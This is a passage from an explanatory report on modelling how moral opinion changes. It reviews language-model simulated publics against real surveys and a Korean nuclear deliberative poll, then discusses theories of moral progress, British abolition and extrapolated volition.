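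The modeller should also fit models with rival rules to the same data. If models based on copying, generational turnover and the exchange of arguments all predict 70% acceptance in 2040, the forecast doesn't depend much on which rule is right. If they predict 55%, 70% and 85%, the modeller should report that whole range, even if each model has a small margin of error.

Finally, the modeller can simulate a few thousand agents on a realistic network and check whether the reduced equations give similar results for the same population. The comparison should include the situations where the reduced model is most likely to fail, such as tightly knit communities, a few very influential people and a share of supporters close to a tipping point. If adding past totals improves the reduced model's predictions, as it did for the two clusters of 5,000 agents, the model leaves out something relevant about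 the population's present state. Close agreement shows only that the reduced model reproduces the larger one, so if the larger model has the wrong rules for how people change their moral views, the reduced model will have the same fault.

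## Can language models stand in for the people?

In the models described so far, the modeller usually decides in advance which moral views are possible and how one agent's view affects another's. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, can supply some of this instead. Researchers give it a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and let many such agents talk to one another in ordinary sentences. The agents produce arguments, and one could propose something that no survey listed, such as a new legal status for unmarried couples. If simulated publics behaved like real ones, a modeller could estimate how a long debate would change a population's moral views without first working out how people change their minds.

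### How a simulated public works

A typical example, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), uses 640 personas, which are invented people modelled on Korean census data. Each persona has an age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and short life story. An agent with one of these personas first chooses privately between two positions on a question. Six agents then form a group. In each of three rounds, every agent reads what the group has said so far and adds two to four sentences. After each round, each agent privately answers the original question again.

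Other researchers base each agent on a real person, giving it the transcript of an interview with that person or a long list of their survey answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), for instance, describes agents that each receive about 175 answers from one respondent.

Jang and colleagues argue that such a simulation can represent a public only if the agents begin with the population's opinions and what they hear from one another affects their conclusions. A lively transcript is not evidence that either condition is met.

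### Do the agents hold real people's opinions?

Long interviews have given some of the best results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. A language model then answered 150 of the survey's questions on behalf of each person, without seeing that person's answers to them.

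| What the answers were based on | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics alone were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic predictions and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that an often-quoted figure of 85% for interview-based agents means 85% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. By that measure, agents given both interview and survey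 answers score about 92%.

However, these agents were too much alike and too consistent. Their answers varied only 87% as much as real people's, and their attitudes correlated more strongly with political ideology (0.38 on average, compared with 0.26 among the participants). The agents also overreacted in five psychology experiments, where the typical effect was nearly five times as large as among the participants. This is a serious weakness for a model of moral change, because an agent may answer like a particular person today but respond to a new argument far more strongly than that person would.

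Researchers can also train a language model further on data for a specific task, which is called fine-tuning. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46%. Predictions also improved for surveys and groups that were not in the training data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, used language models to turn the World Values Survey answers of 480 people in 12 countries into written profiles. Agents with these profiles reproduced 91% of the answers, but this mostly tested recall, since the profiles came from the same answers. When the researchers withheld all answers about one area of values, the agents' accuracy in that area was 5.3% better than an earlier method's.

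A simulation can match how a population answers each question but combine the answers in ways that real people rarely do. For example, if half of a population accepts abortion and half accepts the death penalty, a simulation could get both figures right but pair the two views unrealistically. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by comparing answers to 100 questions at once and measuring how far each real person's answers were from those of the most similar simulated person. A score of 1 on their measure means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be.

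On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A crude method that drew each answer at random from the real results, ignoring the person's other answers, scored 1.16. A statistical method that also preserved the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. The comparison favours the statistical methods because they had access to the real answers, while the language models had little more than demographics. Larger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting beat the method that preserved correlations. Combinations of views matter in moral argument theory because an argument's power to persuade someone depends on their other moral concerns.

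Jang and colleagues found larger errors when they compared their personas with two Korean surveys. Their eight questions, such as whether to put environmental protection before economic growth, were about environmental policy and the low birth rate. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of a demographic group choosing a position differed from the survey figure by 29 percentage points on average. Almost all the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of Koreans.

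The agents also failed to reproduce which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. The other five models got between 29 and 51 right. Adding life stories to the demographics did not improve average accuracy. The personas also varied too little within each group. On the surveys' original questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

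Moral views may be no easier to simulate than the policy priorities that most of these questions cover. In a smaller American test, 97% of personas chose the position on abortion that 61% of Americans hold. Park and colleagues probably got different results because their agents were based on two-hour interviews, which include a good deal about what a person thinks. When a persona is based on an invented life story, the language model has to fill in those views.

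### Do they change their minds because of one another?

In the simulated discussions, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds, and agents increasingly responded to points that others had made. To test whether hearing from others had caused the changes, Jang and colleagues ran the groups again as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the final split was nearly the same as in the discussions, differing on average by less than half an agent in a group of six.

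Hearing other agents had some effect. With GPT-6-sol, a group's result differed between discussion and monologue by about a third of an agent more than it did between two runs of the monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the one question on which the personas were fairly evenly divided. But most of the change in answers did not depend on contact between agents. Some of it was instability, since asking the same question again without discussion changed 16% of answers. The rest seems to have come from the agents' own writing.

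Agents can also change their answers when a question has a correct one. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of a model answered exam questions, and the researchers studied the ones on which the copies disagreed. When a copy reconsidered alone, its answer was stable in only 3,277 of 5,200 cases. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake the changes in the other cases for social influence.

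A small change in the modeller's instructions can make a simulated society look stubborn rather than open-minded. When Jang and colleagues added one line in the first round reminding each agent of the position it had chosen, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, the share fell from 40–49% to 15% or less.

This may explain why Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found so little change in models' answers. Language models without personas debated 50 political and social questions, and in over 90% of comparisons they ended with the answer they had started with. They could see their initial answers throughout. How much agreement they expressed to one another depended heavily on the tone the researcher had asked for. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with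 10% to 19% under hostile ones.

The most useful check is to compare simulated groups with human groups that discussed the same question. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four discussing topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person gave a private opinion before and after the discussion. The researchers then created a language-model agent for each person, using that person's demographics, first opinion and reasons for it. Without further training, the agents converged much more than the people had. Fine-tuning on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, even for groups and topics that were not in the training data, but the agents' private opinions still changed differently from people's.

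### Repeating a real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys at the start, after receiving information, and after a three-day discussion session. For each of six language models, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from participants' records in the first survey, which gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the same question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and discussed the issue in groups of six.

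| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The percentages are the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side. The real panel kept its majority for resuming, while all six simulations ended with a majority for halting. Predicting no change from the first survey would have been off by two points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the simulations. Letting the agents hear one another did not consistently make the simulations more accurate.

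In the real panel, the share of undecided people fell from 36% at the start to 3% by the end, although the balance between the two sides changed little. People mostly used the process to make up their minds.

Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, and 75% when it had no label. Only 34% switched when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Agents that give so little weight to other participants are poorly suited to a model of social influence.

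All six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, so their failure was not due to lacking the answer. Giving the reactors a fictional name did not bring the results more than two points closer to the real ones. The agents did better on group differences than in the earlier surveys. They correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because the records included party support.

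The test also put the agents at a disadvantage. The real panel had expert presentations, moderators and three days, while the agents had two short summaries and three rounds. Each agent was based on only five facts about a person. Agents built from long interviews might do better, and organisers of a future deliberative poll could test this by interviewing participants at length beforehand.

### The pull of the model's own view

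The numerical models of influence may describe agents badly if the agents don't change their views mainly because of one another. The evidence on this is divided. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five agents discuss a fictional man called Noah for 20 rounds and used software to score how positive each message was. Friedkin and Johnsen's model, in which people keep some attachment to their first view, largely fitted the results for four of the five language models tested. The estimated susceptibility to influence averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on the language model, so the agents gave little weight to their first views. But the researchers instructed the agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which comes close to asking them to average.

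Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, reply that some language models do something averaging forbids. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, and each repeatedly saw one other agent's answer. The probability they gave to the correct disease often rose above the highest value that any of them had started with. To explain this, the researchers added a hidden anchor, a view built into the language model that keeps pulling on the agent whatever its neighbours say:

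new view = old view + α × (neighbour's view − old view) + β × (anchor − old view)

Suppose two agents start at 0.3 and 0.5, both have an anchor of 0.9, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. After one round they are at 0.52 and 0.58, above both starting views, and they eventually settle at 0.9. Under DeGroot's rule or Friedkin and Johnsen's, neither agent could pass 0.5.

Pokharel and Dantu tested the idea by fitting the equation to some discussions and using it to predict others. For Llama, the hidden-anchor model explained 44% of the variation in the agents' movements, compared with about 5% for the classic equations. For Qwen, it did no better than the classic equations, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. So some language models are pulled strongly toward a view that none of the agents expressed at first, while others behave more as the classic equations predict.

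When agents discuss a diagnosis, the researcher can check whether they have moved toward the right answer. On a moral question, a group that arrives at a position none of its members held may have discovered something, or may have drifted toward an opinion common in the language model's training data. Jang and colleagues saw signs of drift on six of seven questions, where groups ended in similar places whether all, half or none of their members had supported a given position at the start.

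A simulation can also move in the same direction as people for different reasons. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of the same language model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs and threes for six rounds. In all six models tested, the groups were more willing than a single copy to accept directly harming one person to help several, although for GPT-4.1 this was clear only in groups of three. The groups' judgments did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

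Human groups have shown a similar shift because they gave more weight to consequences. Averaged over all six models, the questionnaire that separates the possible causes gave similar results, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 became more accepting of some actions with the worst overall outcomes. A modeller who checked only the overall shift would miss these differences and could make wrong predictions about dilemmas where rules and consequences favour different choices.

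### Simulated moral evolution and role models

Some researchers use language-model agents to study how a moral outlook spreads in an invented society. In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents live as hunter-gatherers who can hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Some care only about themselves, some about their relatives, some about anyone who returns their concern, and some about everybody. Across 20 runs in four settings, the two most broadly cooperative types survived most reliably and the selfish agents did badly. Which type did best also depended on how hard it was to judge other agents' characters.

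This simulation includes deception, memory and negotiation, which are hard to write into an equation. But the researchers assigned the moral types, and children always inherited their parents' type. The result is therefore about which kinds of agents survive, not how anyone changes a moral view.

*How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven followers who live for 30 days alongside a generous elder called Yuri. Each evening, the followers revise how much they value actions such as sharing and robbery. They became more cooperative within about ten days, and robbery and overexploitation fell by about 65% between the first five days and the last six. When the researchers instead made Yuri selfish on day 15, the values of cooperative and selfish followers diverged. The simulation shows how a role model could change a group's values, but it is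 weak evidence about people because the researchers set up the followers to regard Yuri as important, gave him more than 16 times their health, and ran each version only three times.

A more basic objection is that language models have no interests at stake. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that cooperation and the enforcement of norms arise among beings whose interests can conflict, while a language model only learns to predict what such beings write. For example, an agent can reject footbinding in a simulated debate without facing the risk a Chinese family took of hurting its daughter's chances of marriage.

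In the researchers' own experiment, 540 agents drew supplies from a shared store, and none adopted a strategy of taking as much as possible. In human experiments, about 30% of people contribute nothing, regardless of what others do. The researchers acknowledge that one agent's withdrawals never reduced what was left for the others, so agents had nothing to gain by exploiting the group. The result fits their argument but doesn't test it. They propose training agents in situations where interests conflict, which could show whether the problem lies in language models generally or in how developers now train them.

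### Which uses have support?

The best-supported use of language models is filling gaps in surveys. Agents built from interviews with people can predict how those people would answer new questions, and researchers have measured the errors in these predictions. Fine-tuned models can help predict how groups will answer a survey before anyone runs it. Both uses depend on data from real people, and the evidence comes mainly from present-day surveys.

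Researchers can also use language models to collect arguments. By the end of the discussions that Jang and colleagues examined most closely, agents had given an average of about four distinct reasons each, and about three quarters of them had given reasons for both sides. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) similarly suggests using simulated debates to explore the range of arguments before involving real participants. Even an incomplete list can help, because people can judge each argument for themselves. For instance, participants could rate the arguments as they did in tests of moral argument theory, including arguments about practices too new to have been publicly debated for long.

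But Jang and colleagues had no data on the arguments real people would make, so they could not check what the agents had left out. Comparing simulated debates with transcripts from deliberative polls would help identify missing arguments. The comparison should look especially for arguments from small or unusual groups, since the agents tend to be more alike than the people they represent.

Using simulated publics to predict where a real public would end up after debate has much less support. Researchers already run simulations for policy questions, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists examples including a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and efforts to reduce reluctance to vaccinate. Adding agents reduces random error, but not a bias that all the agents share because they run on the same language model. In the Shin-Kori test, more agents would only have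 given a more precise estimate of the wrong majority.

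## What do theories of moral progress say that the models leave out?

Most of the models so far treat a society as a set of people who hold views and pass them on. Philosophers and sociologists who study moral progress, meaning moral change for the better, usually start from historical episodes such as the end of slavery and ask what made them possible. Their answers include better reasoning, physical security, protest, law and war. Equations for the spread of opinion leave out most of these.

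### Stages of reasoning

From the 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg presented children and adults with dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He sorted people into three levels by the reasons they gave, whatever their answer. At the lowest level, people reason from punishment and personal advantage. At the middle level, they reason from other people's approval and law and order. At the highest, they judge laws themselves by principles such as individual rights. Each level has two stages, and Kohlberg thought people pass through the six stages in order, though many stop early.

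In the 1970s the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas extended this idea to societies. He argued that laws and institutions also embody a level of moral reasoning. A few individuals reach a higher level first, and the society can use their way of thinking to build new institutions when existing ones can't handle a crisis. One of his examples is the rise of early states, in which judges applying a common law replaced retaliation between families. Sauer gives a related account in *Moral Teleology*, in which people in traditional societies cooperate on the basis of shared customs. As those customs erode, people have to reach agreement by talking, and reasons then count for more than rank and tradition.

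To represent this, a model would need to track each agent's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Two agents might both oppose slavery, one because slaves may revolt and the other because people have rights. If revolt became impossible, only the first would have reason to change sides.

Critics object that Kohlberg's highest level describes the ideals of Western liberals. His original subjects were all boys from the Chicago area, and Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that his scale undervalued care for particular people. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the lower stages almost everywhere, but no clear examples of the highest level in traditional village societies. Perhaps villagers seldom face conflicts that call for reasoning at that level, or perhaps the scoring manual didn't cover their principles. A modeller who used the stages to measure progress would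 take a side in this dispute.

### Wider concern and its conditions

The philosopher Peter Singer also explains moral progress through reasoning, but he focuses on whose interests people take into account. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that people who justify their conduct to others have to offer reasons those others could accept, and then find no good reason to limit their concern to their own family or tribe. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces his examples from tribes to nations and then to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Singer also wants the circle of moral concern to include most animals. A model of this process would give each agent weights for how much it cares about relatives, compatriots, foreigners and animals.

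Consistency alone can't widen the circle of moral concern, however. Someone who cares only about their own tribe doesn't contradict themselves if they think that membership of the tribe matters morally. Sauer points out that two cases being alike doesn't settle how to treat them. If two neighbours' lawns are the same in every relevant respect, one could consistently mow both or neither.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that early humans lived in small groups whose members often ignored one another's needs, and that they developed moral rules to repair these failures of altruism. In his view, rules improve when they repair such failures better. For example, some ancient codes punished a killing by putting one of the killer's relatives to death, and later codes punished the killer instead. A model based on Kitcher's theory would have to represent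 agents' needs and the conflicts that arise when others ignore them. The modeller would also have to decide whose needs count, because rules that repair every failure of altruism among free people may leave slavery in place.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell add conditions under which wider moral concern can last, which *Butchering Benevolence* (Sauer, 2019) summarises as favourable social and economic conditions. In their view, people limit their concern to their own group where outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition, and can extend it where life is safe and institutions reward cooperation with strangers. Buchanan and Powell cite the abolition of slavery and the human rights movement in reply to the argument that concern for strangers will always be fragile because humans evolved to cooperate within small groups and distrust outsiders. They take these cases as evidence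 that human psychology is more flexible than that argument assumes.

The models leave out security, which could determine how receptive agents are to arguments on behalf of outsiders. Opinion could then reverse when people feel threatened, which the equations of moral argument theory don't allow. Surveys taken around the London bombings and the arrival of COVID-19 gave mixed evidence for such an effect.

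Sauer's own theory combines several drivers: technology and group size, new ways of holding societies together, knowledge, social movements, and "experiments in living", in which people try out new arrangements. He adds that institutions preserve the gains, so each generation doesn't have to rediscover them. Some norms are also more likely than others to be passed on, for instance because they have strong emotional support, and small differences compound over generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on one norm and an 80% chance of passing on another, the first has a 77% chance of surviving five generations and the second has a 33% chance.

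Sauer thinks these mechanisms make improvement more likely than decline, though they don't guarantee it. But some of them have done great harm. He describes how settled farming made harvests easy to tax, which helped early states form and forced many people into servitude. With so many mechanisms, some of which can lead to either improvement or decline, it is hard to say what historical evidence would count against the theory.

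### Pressure from below

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that people with unchecked power over others tend to confuse what they want with what is right. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French opponent of slavery. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he was willing to have slavery phased out over decades.

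Anderson thinks that argument alone seldom corrects this bias, and that the people who suffer under a rule have to contest it. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she counts argument as a way of contesting a rule, but also litigation, protest and revolution. Such actions make it harder for the powerful to ignore an objection, and can also be evidence against their claims. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North, yet slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves.

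Freed people continued to contest the terms of their work after slavery ended. According to Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

A model would represent this with influence weights that depend on power. A planter might give a field worker's opinion a weight of zero until a strike stops the harvest. But the theory can't explain every case of widening concern, since many countries have passed laws against cruelty to animals even though animals can't organise.

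### British abolition as an exchange of arguments

British campaigners founded a national society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. A modeller could represent this with agents who each support or oppose a ban and occasionally hear an argument from the other side. The abolitionists appealed to the suffering of enslaved people and to their liberty. Tam reports in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that their opponents mostly avoided questions of justice and defended the trade as good for the economy. In moral argument theory, a ban would have a large argument advantage, so support should have grown. The campaign's pamphlets and public meetings would have sped up that growth by exposing more people to the arguments.

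The model therefore gets the direction right. Nobody polled the British public, but votes in the House of Commons allow a rough check on the pace. The last column below starts from the 1791 vote and applies the formula that researchers fitted to American surveys, with one year as the unit of time and an advantage of 0.28, the largest they found on 27 American election-survey questions.

| Year | Votes for abolition | Votes against | Share in favour | Share implied by the formula |
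|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 88 | 163 | 35% | 35% |
| 1796 | 70 | 74 | 49% | 43% |
| 1805 | 70 | 77 | 48% | 58% |
| 1807 | 283 | 16 | 95% | 61% |

Members of Parliament were a tiny and privileged group, and turnout varied widely. Still, support was about the same in 1805 as in 1796 and then nearly doubled in two years. During the 1790s, war with revolutionary France and the slave uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had made reform look dangerous. In 1806 a new government took office, and its leading ministers backed abolition. Some members may then have joined the winning side without changing their minds, as people do in threshold models. The yes-or-no format also leaves out the compromise of 1792, when the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually.

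The start of the campaign also needs explaining, since Quakers had objected to slavery long before 1787. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. In an argument-exchange model, such an event could only appear as an outside shock that suddenly made people hear more arguments.

Tam doubts that moral persuasion was the main cause. In her account, most Britons already knew that slavery was wrong but accepted the trade because they associated national honour with prosperity and the protection of property. The abolitionists addressed them as fellow Britons and argued that the trade betrayed British freedom. It helped that Lord Mansfield had ruled against a slaveholder who wanted to ship a man out of England, because the public took the ruling to mean that slavery was foreign to English law. *Recent Work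 on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) also lists changing honour codes among the causes that researchers have proposed for rapid moral change.

If Tam is right, the theory's way of scoring arguments misses much of what persuaded people. Appeals to national honour belong under loyalty, which doesn't count toward an argument advantage. Liberty does count, but both sides claimed it. Defenders of the slave trade meant the freedom to buy and sell property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's arbitrary power. People rating the arguments today would probably count liberty in the abolitionists' favour, but Britons in 1780 might not have.

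Her claim that the public already knew slavery was wrong is less secure. She quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer, who recalled in 1805 that even strong supporters of English freedom had never questioned the justice of slavery. If Bisset was right, many people did have to change their moral views. Without private surveys from the time, it is hard to tell people who saw nothing wrong with slavery from those who objected but kept quiet.

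Tam also disputes Anderson's use of the British case. Most of the founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the movement. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, campaigned in Britain with the Sons of Africa, but black abolitionists were a small minority. Revolts in the colonies and on slave ships led some former sailors and slaveholders to become activists. But enslaved people had always rebelled, so Tam thinks rebellion alone can't explain the breakthrough between 1787 and 1807.

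In the 2015 model by Eriksson and Strimling, how often people hear another group's arguments depends partly on that group's power to make itself heard. Suppose 10% of Britons and all enslaved people support abolition. A Briton who hears from enslaved people in one conversation out of 1,000 will encounter a supporter 10.1% of the time. At one conversation in ten, that rises to 19%. But the model still treats an enslaved person's testimony as one more opinion, when it might contain facts that nobody else present knew.

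The role of economic interests is less clear. Tam reports that Parliament did not ban the slave trade for national economic gain. Guelzo, reviewing the historian Seymour Drescher's work on the later emancipation of slaves in the West Indies, likewise describes a campaign driven by belief in free labour. In this account, campaigners held that belief despite evidence that slave plantations suited certain crops and despite the discouraging results of early emancipation in Haiti and Sierra Leone. Sauer, by contrast, thinks that successful trials of free labour, such as sugar production in Jamaica, helped to convince sceptics.

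Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. After emancipation, many freed people grew food for themselves and refused to work long hours. Tam, drawing on Anderson's work, recounts that white observers took this as a sign that freed people couldn't handle freedom. But the freed people were using their freedom to feed their families and recover from years of exhaustion. A model that lets agents learn from experiments would need to specify whose judgement of the results they hear.

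The vote of 1807 did not end forced labour either. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that same year that slaves were not yet ready for freedom, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*. When slavery in the British West Indies formally ended in 1834, most freed people had to work 45 unpaid hours a week for their former masters until 1838. The British government also helped bring indentured workers from India, bound by contract to an employer. Hui and Kambhampati's *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* examines how people justified this while economists were praising individual liberty. A model that recorded only whether Britons approved of slavery would miss all of this.

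### Stricter norms through unequal punishment

Few researchers have turned ideas about long-run moral development into equations. One attempt concerns what the sociologist Norbert Elias called the civilizing process, in which Europeans became less tolerant of violence and of practices such as spitting at the table. In *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process*, Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra (2018) note that norms about violence and hygiene have tended to become stricter in many societies.

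The Institute for Futures Studies' *The road to civilization goes through threat and punishment* describes a formal model of how norms become stricter. The model assumes that people who prefer stricter norms are more likely to punish looser behaviour than people who prefer looser norms are to punish stricter behaviour, because someone less careful than you about violence or bodily fluids seems threatening, while someone more careful does not. It shows how this imbalance can make norms steadily stricter through everyday encounters. A norm that only a small part of the population holds can eventually change the majority's behaviour, because people adjust to avoid punishment.

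In a simplified example, 20% of people want a strict norm and punish looser behaviour in half of their encounters with it. The other 80% punish overly strict behaviour only 5% of the time. Someone who behaves loosely then faces a 10% chance of punishment in each encounter, compared with 4% for someone who behaves strictly. With these punishment rates, strict behaviour is safer when more than about 9% of people want the strict norm. If nobody punished strictness, even the smallest such minority would make strict behaviour safer.

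Strimling and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in survey experiments, which is weaker evidence than a match with several centuries of history. The mechanism depends on people being able to punish those who threaten them. An enslaved person could rarely punish a violent master, so norms against violence could grow stricter among free people while masters kept whipping their slaves. The mechanism also doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. If people see homosexuality as a threat, the same imbalance would make norms against it stricter, but in many countries those norms have loosened.

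Psychologists have also formalised how children learn moral rules, which could help a modeller decide what views young agents start with. Sauer describes research by Shaun Nichols and colleagues, who argue that children infer rules from evidence much as a statistician would. If someone rolls a die ten times and never gets more than a 4, the die probably has four sides, because a four-sided die is about 58 times as likely as a six-sided one to produce that result. Similarly, a child who hears many rules about what people must not do, and none about what they must not allow, can infer that moral rules mainly concern actions. But children in a slaveholding society would learn that society's rules just as efficiently.

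### When is a change progress?

A model can't supply the standard for judging whether a change is progress, and philosophers disagree about which standard to use. A utilitarian might measure total happiness. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that every government should secure, including bodily health and control over one's environment. Sauer and colleagues prefer a standard with several dimensions because gains on a single measure can hide losses on others.

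People disagree even about whether changes that everyone welcomes count as moral progress. Murder rates in Europe have fallen sharply since about 1450, largely because states became better at keeping the peace. In *What Is Moral Progress?*, Buchanan and Powell call a change moral progress in the full sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or results from people using them. By that definition, much of the fall in murder may not qualify.

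Many researchers avoid choosing a standard by starting with changes they expect readers to applaud, such as abolition and gay rights, and looking for a theory that explains them. Critics cited by Sauer and colleagues object that this takes present-day Western opinion for granted. A list chosen this way will also make history look more like steady improvement than it was. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown believes the story of abolition suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* points out that social movements can be reactionary or fail.

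Anderson tries to judge moral change without assuming that current beliefs are correct. She compares contention from below with placebo-controlled trials, which guard against wishful thinking. A trial can still give a wrong answer, but its result deserves more confidence than a doctor's impression. Similarly, she argues, a moral conclusion deserves more confidence if people reached it under conditions that counteract the bias of the powerful.

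A modeller could apply this test by recording whether the people affected by a practice were able to challenge it. The test works fairly well for slavery, where it is now obvious who was affected. It is much harder to apply to abortion or meat-eating, because people disagree about whether a fetus's or a pig's objections would count.

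## What would turn a forecast of moral opinion into an estimate of extrapolated values?

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated values with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. A good forecaster would predict that Fred asks for box A, but Fred would want box B if he knew where the diamond was. Researchers test models of moral opinion by predicting what people will actually say, which is like predicting Fred's request for box A. To estimate extrapolated values, a modeller also has to change what the agents know, how they reason and how they influence one another.

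### What each clause requires

Yudkowsky describes people's extrapolated wishes as those they would have if they "knew more", "thought faster", were "more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". A model would need a different change to represent each of these conditions.

To estimate what people would value if they knew more, a modeller has to record the factual beliefs behind their moral views. Suppose 36% of a population opposes unmarried cohabitation, and a third of them object only because they think it harms children. If they are mistaken, correcting the belief would reduce opposition to 24%. A model that stores only a yes or no for each person can't make this calculation. *Position* (2026), a paper on what values AI should have, points out that researchers can already check accuracy against outside evidence, which they can't do for the final output of coherent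 extrapolated volition (CEV).

Arbital lists hearing more arguments separately from learning more facts. Moral argument theory assumes a fixed set of arguments, so a modeller would have to collect new arguments and ask people to rate them.

"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a simpler way after another week of thought. To represent this, the agents in an opinion model need to reason between conversations, such as by checking whether an argument is valid and whether their own views contradict one another. Running the model for more rounds isn't enough, and neither is raising the chance that an argument changes someone's mind, which in moral argument theory only brings the same result sooner.

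Yudkowsky illustrates the third clause with Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow one day. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. In a model, this means changing the rules of influence that people would disown if they understood them.

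The last of the four clauses requires agents to interact, but not in every way real people do. Yudkowsky suggests that people might not want the extrapolation to include a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

He also wants the procedure to respect people's wishes about the procedure itself. A modeller would ask whether Fred wants his hatred to count before asking what Fred wants. After reflection, people might choose to replace the entire method with another.

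### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. One of them, spread, is how unpredictable the wish is. A modeller can estimate it by repeating a simulation with different random choices and different plausible settings. The spread is low if 98% of runs end with nearly everyone accepting cohabitation, and high if 55% do.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone's wish is muddled if they would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if they didn't get one.

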